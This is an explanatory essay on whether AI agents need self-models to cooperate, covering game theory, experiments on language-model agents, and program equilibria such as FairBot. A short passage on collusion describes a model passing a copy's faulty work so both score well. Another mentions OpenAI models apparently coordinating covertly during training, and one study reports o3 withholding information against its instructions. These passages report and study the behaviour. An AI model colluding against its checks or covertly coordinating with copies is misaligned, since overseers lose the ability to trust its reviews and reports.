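# Do AI agents need accurate models of themselves to cooperate?

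## What does it mean for an agent to model itself, and what counts as cooperation?

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by sending messages, making offers, spending money or working through a task with little supervision. Most agents now run on a large language model, a system that learns from a great deal of text and writes replies. People choose from a fairly small number of these models, so two agents working for different users may well be copies of the same one. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They have mostly considered distinct people or firms and asked what each player must know about the other, but when the players are copies, we can also ask what an agent must know about itself.

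Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real market in which 69 employees each let an agent running on the company's model, Claude, buy and sell their belongings. The market ran in four parallel versions, and in two of them every agent used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. In one of those two, the version that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in all, without going back to their users for approval. In an all-Opus market, one instance of the model asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. The two instances had the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, but their instructions differed because each worked from an interview with a different person. What would either have needed to know about itself or the other for the two to do well together?

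Such meetings may not be rare. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. But according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, two agents would have to share four things to be exact copies: the base model, its quantization (how coarsely the operator rounds the weights to save memory), the surrounding software that runs the agent, and the prompt. The two agents haggling over the bike had different prompts, so they were close relatives at most.

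### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A swap is easier to analyse than a haggle, which has many possible prices. Suppose two users each own an object worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other user. Each user's agent must either send the object or keep it. The agents act at the same time, with no way to check on each other and no prospect of dealing again. If both send, each user gives up 1 and receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If both keep, each gains 0. If only one sends, its user loses 1 and the other user gains 3.

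| Own payoff, partner's payoff | Partner cooperates (sends) | Partner defects (keeps) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (send) | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect (keep) | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess. The swap follows a story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), where Bill and Rose each own a cap that the other would rather have.

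If the partner cooperates, an agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting gets the agent 1 more in both cases, so it is better even if the agent has no idea which case it is in. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 0 to −1. It is the only one. If both players cooperate, either could go from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one defects, the other could go from −1 to 0 by defecting too. Randomizing does not add another equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with probability p earns p less on average than one who always defects, so p must be 0 in equilibrium.

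The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that this argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, not its partner's payoffs or whether its partner is rational. By extension, a player also doesn't need to know how it makes its own decisions. Self-knowledge can matter in this game only if the standard set-up changes, perhaps by dropping the assumption that the two choices are independent.

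Hammond and colleagues use driving as a simple example of a coordination game. Everyone can keep left or keep right, and danger comes only from mixing the two. A driver who knows the local rule has no incentive to break it, so the only difficulty is matching the other driver's action.

"Cooperate" is the name of a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperation in the ordinary sense requires more than one agent. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats cooperation as agents improving their joint welfare. More exactly, the agents reach a Pareto-superior outcome, one that is better for at least one of them and worse for none, when they could have ended up with an inferior one. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-superior to mutual defection. When only one agent cooperates, it gets −1 and its partner gets 3, which is not cooperation in this sense.

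The definition doesn't specify a motive, which can cause confusion. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have the conditions that enable it, such as a way to communicate or a reputation to protect. Agents can also want to cooperate for different reasons. They argue that an agent that helps a copy out of concern for their group should keep helping when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, while an agent that helps because copies share its goals should stop. Enough concern for the partner also removes the dilemma. An agent that gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own values mutual cooperation at 4, a lone defection by either side at 2 and mutual defection at 0, so it does better by cooperating whatever the partner does. The payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma must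 therefore already include any concern the agents have for each other.

### Self-model, partner model, reputation, commitment

When people say that two agents cooperate because they "understand each other," they may mean an agent's model of itself, its model of its partner, the partner's model of it, or some combination of these. They often include a binding commitment too, though it need not involve understanding. An agent can have any one of these four without the others.

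A self-model is an agent's representation of its own decision procedure, dispositions or future actions. For example, a seller's agent might accept any offer of $50 or more for a bike and be able to report this rule correctly. Even so, it may be unable to predict a stranger's offers, the stranger may not know the rule, and the agent's user could change the rule an hour later.

Suppose a pricing program has learned from a year of records to forecast what a rival shop will charge tomorrow. It then charges the price that has earned the most after similar forecasts. The program has a good model of its partner but no representation of how it sets its own prices. Its owner has promised nothing, and if it trades under a new name, the rival has no model of it. Researchers use the term theory of mind for a richer way of modeling a partner, in which an agent represents the other's beliefs and aims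 as well as its likely actions. Theory of mind is higher-order when the agent also represents the other agent's model of it.

Tit-for-tat shows that a partner can model an agent that has no model of itself. The strategy, used in repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A program that plays it stores only that move and forecasts neither the partner nor itself. Yet anyone who has played it for a few rounds can predict what it will do, unless its owner replaces it. Dafoe and colleagues count this clarity among its critical properties. They also describe tit-for-tat as taking implicit account of how others will respond. That seems right about the strategy's design, but the foresight comes from whoever picked the strategy, or from the evolutionary process that produced it.

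A commitment device is anything that binds an agent in advance to act in a stated way, such as a contract, a mediator or a published program. It can bind an agent that doesn't know about it, but the partner has to know about it for it to influence the partner's choice. Suppose a buyer puts the money for a bike in escrow, with orders to release it on delivery, and tells neither the buying agent nor the seller. The agent is bound because it can't hold the money back, but the seller will bargain as warily as with any stranger.

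Self-knowledge has tended to get less attention than other kinds of understanding. Dafoe and colleagues sort the capabilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Under understanding, they have headings for the world, behaviour, preferences and recursive beliefs (beliefs about what others believe), but none for an agent's understanding of itself. This omission makes sense for people and firms, because knowing oneself well is only of limited use in predicting others.

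If two agents are exact copies in the same situation, and both know it, then an agent's model of itself is also a model of its partner, and the partner's model of itself is a model of the agent. Three of the four things merge, and only commitment stays separate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical work on agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict, builds on a weaker form of this link. Its agents forecast their own actions jointly with what they will observe, so they can use what they learn about themselves to predict others. Perrault and Wilder discuss incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training runs, and raise the possibility that near-duplicates are simply good at guessing where their fellows would look for a message board. Such an agent would only need to work out where it would look itself. They leave open whether this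 or a sense of common interest explains what the models did.

### What "accurate" can mean

A program can know itself by having its own code. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a program that cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program needs an exact copy of its own code to make the comparison, but it makes no predictions. Language models differ because most of what determines their behaviour is in billions of weights that they do not receive as input.

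Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a market regulator that runs copies of a trading agent in a simulated exchange, where the regulator can spot and fine a harmful strategy that is hard to detect in the real one. The agent could know every line of its own code and still be unable to tell which exchange it was in.

A self-model can also be accurate in the sense that it lets an agent correctly predict its own actions. For example, an agent might forecast that it will send the object, and an experimenter can then check whether it does. We use this standard of accuracy below because it can be scored. An agent doesn't need access to its code to meet it, just as people predict much of their own behaviour without knowing how their neurons produce it. When an agent makes the forecast with the same model it uses to predict the rest of the world, this is called self-prediction.

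An agent might also know how similar it is to another agent. This knowledge is about a pair of agents, and an agent can have it without either of the other kinds. Kundu and colleagues consider agents that do not share all their code but know that they gave the same responses, decisions and justifications 95% of the time in extensive outside tests. An agent could have that figure, a similarity signal, and still be unable to say what it will do next. The two agents might also differ in the decision at hand, since the other 5% might be exactly the cases where one of them can gain by defecting.

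It is also hard to tell from the outside which differences between agents matter. In Anthropic's market, one user asked for and got an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. Other users asked their agents to bargain hard, but those instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or, after controlling for asking prices, on what sellers earned. This was a small pilot with volunteers, but it suggests that two instances of the same model can sound very different and still bargain in much the same way.

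### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

"Do AI agents need accurate models of themselves to cooperate?" combines several questions that call for different evidence. One clear case of agents cooperating without an accurate self-model would show that such a model isn't necessary. Testing whether it is sufficient means giving two agents accurate self-models, changing nothing else, and seeing whether they cooperate. The payoffs stay the same, nobody signs a contract, and neither agent learns anything about the other except what follows from knowing itself.

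Two competing theories of rational choice give different accounts of how an agent should act on what it knows. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news, counting what it reveals about similar agents. An evidential reasoner therefore values cooperation using the probability that its partner cooperates given that it cooperates itself, written p(C₂ | C₁). Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose by what its action causes, ignoring mere correlation with other agents' choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, a causal reasoner replaces p(C₂ | C₁) with the probability that the partner would cooperate if the reasoner did, which for two isolated players is the same whichever move the reasoner makes. The theories can recommend different choices to an agent that faces its own copy, and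 philosophers still dispute whether cooperating with a copy is rational.

Whether self-knowledge helps cooperation is a question of degree. An ideal test would hold the payoffs, the partner and the commitments fixed, make the self-model more or less accurate, and measure whether the rate of cooperation changes. This is hard to do when the agents are copies of each other, because whatever an agent learns about itself also changes what it believes about its partner. Perrault and Wilder stress that many mechanisms can produce the same cooperative behaviour, and recommend combining several experiments that rest on different assumptions.

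Cooperation between agents can also harm others. If the two agents in the table are rival sellers, they cooperate by both holding out for a high price and defect by undercutting each other. Their payoffs can be the same as in the swap, but the buyers, who do not appear in the table, are better off when the sellers defect. Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents at the expense of outsiders or of the purpose the agents were set to serve. Hammond and colleagues note that older definitions usually involve secrecy, and often a broken law or rule. These definitions fit AI systems imperfectly, because it may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple pricing algorithm, and existing law may not cover what it does. They also extend the term to agents that have no reason to compete but share an aim that people do not want. For example, a model is colluding in this sense if its job is to check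 another copy's work, and it finds faults in the work but passes it anyway so that both score well.

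## Can contracts, mediators and repeated play replace self-knowledge?

In the swap, an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, and knowing itself better does not change that. People in this position often change the game by signing a contract, hiring a mediator, dealing repeatedly with the same partner, or asking others about a stranger. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these four devices on language models under the names contracting, mediation, repetition and reputation. Any of them might let agents cooperate even if they cannot predict their own behavior.

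### How each device changes the incentives

Suppose the two agents sign a contract before the swap. An agent that keeps its object while the other sends must pay a fine to the victim, and an outsider, such as a court or a payment platform, collects it. If the fine is f, a lone defector gets 3 − f and its victim gets −1 + f. With a fine of 1.5, the payoffs are:

| Own payoff, partner's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
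|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the partner cooperates, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0.5 by cooperating, because the compensation exceeds its loss, and 0 by defecting. The partner faces the same payoffs, so cooperation now strictly dominates defection for both, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any fine above 1 has this effect, because without the fine an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. At exactly 1, the agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

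It matters who receives the fine, because if the court kept it, a lone cooperator would still get −1, compared with 0 for defecting, so mutual defection would remain a second equilibrium. It also matters that both agents sign. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that payments each player promises on its own do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each agent can act for itself or delegate its decision to a mediator, whose plan both agents know in advance. One possible plan is to send both objects if both agents delegate, but to keep the object of an agent that delegates alone. Under this plan, if the partner delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating and at most 0 by acting for itself, because the mediator then defects for the partner. If the partner acts for itself, delegating amounts to defecting, which is the best reply. An agent therefore never loses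 by delegating. This result depends on the mediator's plan. Tewolde and colleagues print a sample prompt in which the mediator cooperates however many agents delegate. Delegating to that mediator is the same as cooperating, so the dilemma remains.

When two agents interact repeatedly, an agent that defects can lose its partner's future cooperation. Suppose that after each swap, the same two agents swap again with probability δ. The partner plays "grim trigger", which means it cooperates until the agent defects once and then always defects. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects at once earns 3 and then nothing. Cooperating is at least as good if δ is 1/3 or more. Tewolde and colleagues used 0.8, which gives five swaps on average and a total of 10 for cooperating, compared with 3 for defecting at once. The agents must not know which round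 is the last. If they did, they would defect in it, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

An agent with such a partner needs to know the partner's rule, but it hardly needs to know its own future moves. Even if it is going to defect in the next round whatever happens, cooperating now earns it 2 plus a 0.8 chance of 3, or 4.4 on average, which is more than the 3 it would get by defecting now.

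Reputation can sustain cooperation even when partners change, because new partners can see what an agent did to others. But it can be hard to tell a selfish defector from an agent that was punishing one. Under a rule called the standing norm, everyone begins in good standing and loses it only by defecting against partners in good standing. Agents cooperate with those in good standing and defect against the rest. To apply the rule, an agent needs to know whom its partner has met, and whom those agents had met before. It also has to track its own standing, because a partner doesn't lose standing by defecting against it while it is in bad standing. This is a kind of self-knowledge, but it concerns past conduct, so an agent can have it without predicting anything.

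Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium, given a high enough chance of further rounds for the last two. None of them guarantees cooperation, because it is also an equilibrium for all players to always defect and reject every contract.

### The theory of commitment

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gives the classic account of why a party might want to bind itself. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. Even at a price of $16,001, he would spend $21,001 in total on a house worth $20,000 to him, so he would refuse. If the seller can see the bet and would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the buyer gets his price.

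Without the bet, the buyer could only say that he was firmly resolved. Schelling wonders whether such a buyer knows what he would do next if the tactic failed. The bet means that neither side has to predict how long his resolve will last.

Schelling's buyer wants a larger share of the gains, and if the buyer and seller bind themselves to incompatible prices, there is no sale. A one-sided commitment also doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent visibly binds itself to send its object, its partner still gets 3 by keeping its own object and 2 by sending it, so the agent's commitment has to depend on what the partner commits to.

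Unlike simple commitments, conditional ones can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 but promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each commit to matching the other's move, they could both cooperate or both defect, and either outcome would satisfy their commitments.

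Their solution is to make each commitment device respond to the other player's device rather than to the move it produces. They illustrate this with a divorcing couple whose payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for a spouse than any other choice, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate. Published programs that respond to each other's code are commitments of the same kind.

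The theorem covers every game with two players and finitely many moves. For each such game, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of devices that players may use or decline. Every pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions results from some equilibrium in the choice of devices. The players must be able to reach the pair by coordinating their moves, perhaps with a lottery, and it must give each player at least what that player could secure if the other did its worst. The theorem is called a "folk theorem" because it resembles a result about repeated games that circulated among game theorists. It covers the same payoffs as that result, but without any repetition.

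In the swap, an agent can secure 0 by defecting. The theorem therefore allows payoffs of 2 each, 0 each, or a coin toss between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection that gives one agent 2.5 on average and the other 0.5. Kalai and colleagues recognise that agents may struggle to settle on one of so many equilibria. They picture a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where nothing happens unless both sign the same one. Without talking, the two would probably fail to pick the same contract, but even non-binding talk would make success fairly likely.

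The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. Agents haggling over a bike do not, since each side has reason to hide the worst price it would accept. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to such cases with devices that reveal private information only under set conditions. It gives sufficient conditions for efficient outcomes without a mediator.

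### What language models do with these devices

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The six models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pricing game in which sellers gain by undercutting each other, a game in which an investor must trust a partner to share the returns, and a three-player game about paying into a common pot. The prompts hid the names of the games and told each model to maximise its own points. For mediation and contracting, the models first proposed designs and then voted on which to use, which helps with the problem of choice that Kalai and colleagues describe. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

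The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates fully. The first column shows the average over all match-ups. The second comes from replicator dynamics, a simulation in which the models start with equal shares of a population and those that earn more gain share over 1,000 steps.

| Device | Equal mix of models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
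| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not computed |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners too | 0.227 | not computed |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a device, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games, but the simulation eliminated such cooperators. With a device, the same selection for individual payoff favoured cooperation. The simulation changes only how common each model is, and the models don't learn during it. The scores near 1 therefore show that some models could already cooperate almost perfectly with each other, and that doing so earned higher payoffs than the other models' behaviour.

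The first column is more informative about mixed groups of models. All the mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, so the large differences in results presumably come from how well the models used them. Contracting beat mediation largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

Reputation worked less well with the richer records, which goes against the theory, since the standing norm needs them. But almost two-thirds of the gap comes from the trust game alone. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the history and the chance of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the richer records did better in two of the five settings. It seems safer to conclude that the extra information didn't help than that it did harm. Both versions of reputation did much worse than repetition, and under reputation the models cooperated less with partners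 that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

Tewolde and colleagues offer several explanations that their experiments don't test. They speculate that models defect even without step-by-step reasoning because developers now train them on text from reasoning models. They suggest that richer records may have hurt because models, possibly like people, do better with simple rules for judging others, or because long histories are hard for models to manage. They suspect that the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is simple or common in training data.

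### When helping costs nothing

If bad incentives were the only obstacle, agents should cooperate once helping has no downside for them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with ten copies of one model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information that other agents might hold. An agent could send any piece it had without penalty and keep a copy. The agents' instructions were to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks.

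Among the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that ceiling, o3-mini 50% and OpenAI's more capable o3 only 17%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered all requests, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and submit its work. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15%. In 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting, o3 explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip." Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such discussion in their notes.

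The evidence of withholding information is strong for o3 but weaker for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also count as failing to cooperate. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and hardly ever wrote about withholding. Its output fell from 50% to 17% of the ceiling when software took over the requests, although this should have made its task easier. Perhaps there were more automatic requests than it could handle.

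Giving o3 a bonus for each piece it sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised its output by 191%, even though it had no reason to withhold pieces without the bonus. But its output with the bonus was still only about half the ceiling, and stating the best policy in the prompt, with no bonus, raised output by 83%, so something besides the payoffs was holding it back. Judging by its notes, o3 seems to have misread the situation as a market, which is a mistake about the game and not obviously one about itself.

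### What an agent must still know about itself

Contracts and mediators remove one use for self-knowledge. If a third party will fine an agent for breaking a contract, the agent can reassure its partner without being able to promise, or even predict, that it will comply. An agent that delegates its move to a mediator doesn't have to predict its own move at all. If the mediator is well designed, delegating is at least as good for the agent as anything it might have done alone, so it doesn't need to know what it would have done.

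Choosing a contract, however, can require a player to forecast its own move as well as its partner's. Tewolde and colleagues reason backwards in their proof that contracts can work, from what the players would do under the contract, to whether they would sign it, to how they would vote and what they would propose. A player that reasons this way has to include itself in the forecast. This usually goes unnoticed because game theorists assume that a player will do whatever is best for it. Under that assumption, an agent can forecast its own move by working out the best one, and it needs no other model of itself.

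An agent that assumes it will act rationally will be wrong about itself if it doesn't reliably do what it has worked out to be best. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one action was better whatever the other players did, yet chose at random to "stay unpredictable."

How much an agent needs to know about its own habits before signing depends on the contract. Suppose an agent signs, its partner cooperates, and the agent defects with probability q despite a fine of f. It earns 2 − q(f − 1) on average, compared with 0 if nobody signs and both defect. With a fine of 1.5, it earns at least 1.5 even if it always defects, so it can safely sign without knowing its own habits. With a fine of 11, it loses by signing if it defects more than one time in five. One sample contract in the benchmark has similarly heavy terms, paying a player 18 points for one action and charging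 3 for the other, in games where full cooperation never earns a player more than 10.

Some models gained from contracts at the expense of others. The version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.138 under contracting, higher than the payoff for full cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 0.450. The experiment can't show whether models like GPT-4o misjudged themselves, their partners or the arithmetic, because Tewolde and colleagues did not take the simple extra step of asking models to predict their own moves before signing. They had another model sort the reasoning behind decisions into 15 categories, but none covered an agent's predictions about itself. The closest category, choosing a simple strategy so that the other player can anticipate it, almost never came up.

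All of this assumes that the enforcer does its job. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. He adds that in many real cases, such as a union leader's public demands, even the side that made the commitment doesn't know quite how strong it is. An AI agent may be in a similar position if its user can cancel a payment or rewrite its instructions after it has signed. To judge how strong its commitment is, the agent would have to predict what it will do under instructions it hasn't yet seen.

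## How do programs that read each other's code cooperate?

The flexible lawyer in the divorce example cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. A computer program can follow the same kind of rule if it can read the other player's program. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other's program as input and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

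The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the main idea further back, to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, who showed that programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Ariel Rubinstein made the same point in a 1998 book.

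Even when programs read each other's code, keeping the object in the swap earns an agent 1 more than sending it, whatever the partner does. The usual argument for defection is based on this comparison, with the partner's move held fixed. But a player who replaces a cooperative program with a selfish one also changes the text that the partner's program reads, and so may change the partner's move. Programs can cooperate this way only because a submitted program is a commitment device, meaning that its owner can't look at the other program and then change the move.

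Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it, the average payoffs possible in a program equilibrium are those that meet nearly the same two conditions as in Kalai and colleagues' commitment theorem. Each player must still get at least what it could secure if the others did their worst, but the players must reach the payoffs by randomizing independently, without a shared lottery.

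For example, one program equilibrium of the swap gives the first player 2.5 and the second 0.5. Both players submit the same text, which has a separate instruction for each of them. If the two programs' texts match, the first player's program sends its object half the time and the second player's program always sends. If the texts differ, a program with this text keeps its object. The second player gets only 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, but would get at most 0 by submitting any other program.

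A shared lottery would make no difference in the swap. Each player's average payoff is three times the probability that its partner sends, minus the probability that the player sends, so correlating their moves doesn't change it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to submit the right programs.

### CliqueBot: cooperating with an exact copy

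The simplest cooperative program, which Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, compares the other program's code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

```
CliqueBot(partner):
    if the partner's text is identical to CliqueBot's text:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
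```

Two CliqueBots cooperate because each finds that the other's code matches its own. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a partner that defects against it. It cooperates only with copies of itself, which also cooperate with it.

A partner can't get 3 from an unexploitable program, so the most it can get is 2, when both cooperate. If two copies of an unexploitable program cooperate with each other, then neither player can gain by switching programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

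CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison, but a text can't include a full copy of itself, since the copy would have to include another copy, and so on. Programmers get around this by quining. The program stores a template of its code with one gap, together with an instruction to fill the gap with the template. Following the instruction produces the whole text, including the instruction. In practice, the program may have access to its own file instead, and Oesterheld notes that the results are the same either way.

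CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even by a blank line. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different version. The two versions follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so they defect against each other and their owners get 0 instead of 2. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone would then have to do all the reasoning about which programs to cooperate with before the game starts.

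### FairBot: cooperating on proof

A program would do better to respond to what its partner does than to how the partner's code is written. One way is to run the partner's program and see what it does. But if the partner does the same, each run starts another run, and neither program ever finishes. FairBot avoids this by looking for a mathematical proof that the partner will cooperate with it. Vladimir Slepnev worked out the idea in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues developed it.

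```
FairBot(partner):
    if there is a proof that partner(FairBot) = cooperate:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

Here "partner(FairBot)" is the move the partner makes when it reads FairBot's text. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can deal with programs and proofs because both are strings of symbols, which logicians can code as numbers.

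FairBot cooperates only if it proves that its partner will cooperate. As long as the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, a partner that it proves will cooperate does so, and FairBot is therefore unexploitable. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

It's much harder to see what FairBot does against itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so the proof seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the programs would find no proof and would defect.

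The programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true," it can also prove P.

For most statements, a proof wouldn't make them true. FairBots are unusual because a proof that they cooperate causes them to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues work through the argument for two FairBots whose texts may differ:

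1. The code shows that the first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, and that the second cooperates if there is a proof that the first does.
2. Any proof that both cooperate also yields a proof that each one does, which is what the two programs are looking for.
3. So if "both cooperate" is provable, both cooperate.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "both cooperate."
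5. Each search succeeds, and both programs cooperate.

Critch and colleagues outline how to construct the proof in step 4. Logicians can write a sentence that refers to itself, in this case "If this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can then also prove that the sentence is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together, the sentence and this fact give a proof that both programs cooperate, which the programs find, so they cooperate. This reasoning shows that if the sentence is provable, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what the sentence states, so the reasoning proves it. The sentence is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. Because the sentence refers to itself directly, the proof doesn't require an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

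FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and ignores proofs of defection, so only cooperation can come about because it is provable. This is why two FairBots cooperate, even though mutual defection seems just as consistent at first, since both would defect if they found no proof.

### DupocBot: a search that ends

No one could run FairBot as written. No general method can decide whether a statement has a proof, so FairBot's search for one might never end. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation," stops after a fixed amount of searching.

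```
DupocBot(partner):
    check every possible proof of up to k characters
    if one proves that partner(DupocBot) = cooperate:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

Two DupocBots cooperate only if the self-fulfilling proof fits within k characters. If k is 10, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because ten characters are too few for a proof about a program. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) addresses this problem with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The proof has to mention k, but writing k takes only as many characters as it has digits, and the whole proof grows much more slowly than k. When k is above some threshold, the proof fits and the two DupocBots cooperate.

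DupocBot can cooperate with a program whose code differs from its own. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different axioms. But if a partner would cooperate and its code is so complicated that no short proof of this exists, DupocBot defects and the partner gets −1.

The search is also very slow, because checking strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the order doesn't affect the result, so two programs that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots could run on an ordinary computer with a better search method, but leave this as an open problem.

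They also suggest an analogy with human institutions, in which two companies inspect each other's rules and staff and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Unlike the contracts in the previous section, the statement involves no fine or enforcer. It works only if each company already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will.

### CupodBot: the benefit of the doubt

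CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection," seems friendlier.

```
CupodBot(partner):
    check every possible proof of up to k characters
    if one proves that partner(CupodBot) = defect:
        defect
    otherwise:
        cooperate
```

CupodBot never exploits its partner, because it defects only after proving that the partner will defect. But two CupodBots defect against each other if k is large enough. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. Two DupocBots cooperate by the same reasoning, because DupocBot responds to a proof of cooperation by cooperating.

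Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot exploits CupodBot but could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a specific proof system. The proof relies on a symmetry between the two programs, since swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot's code. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects, so the swap also exchanges the statements they are trying to prove.

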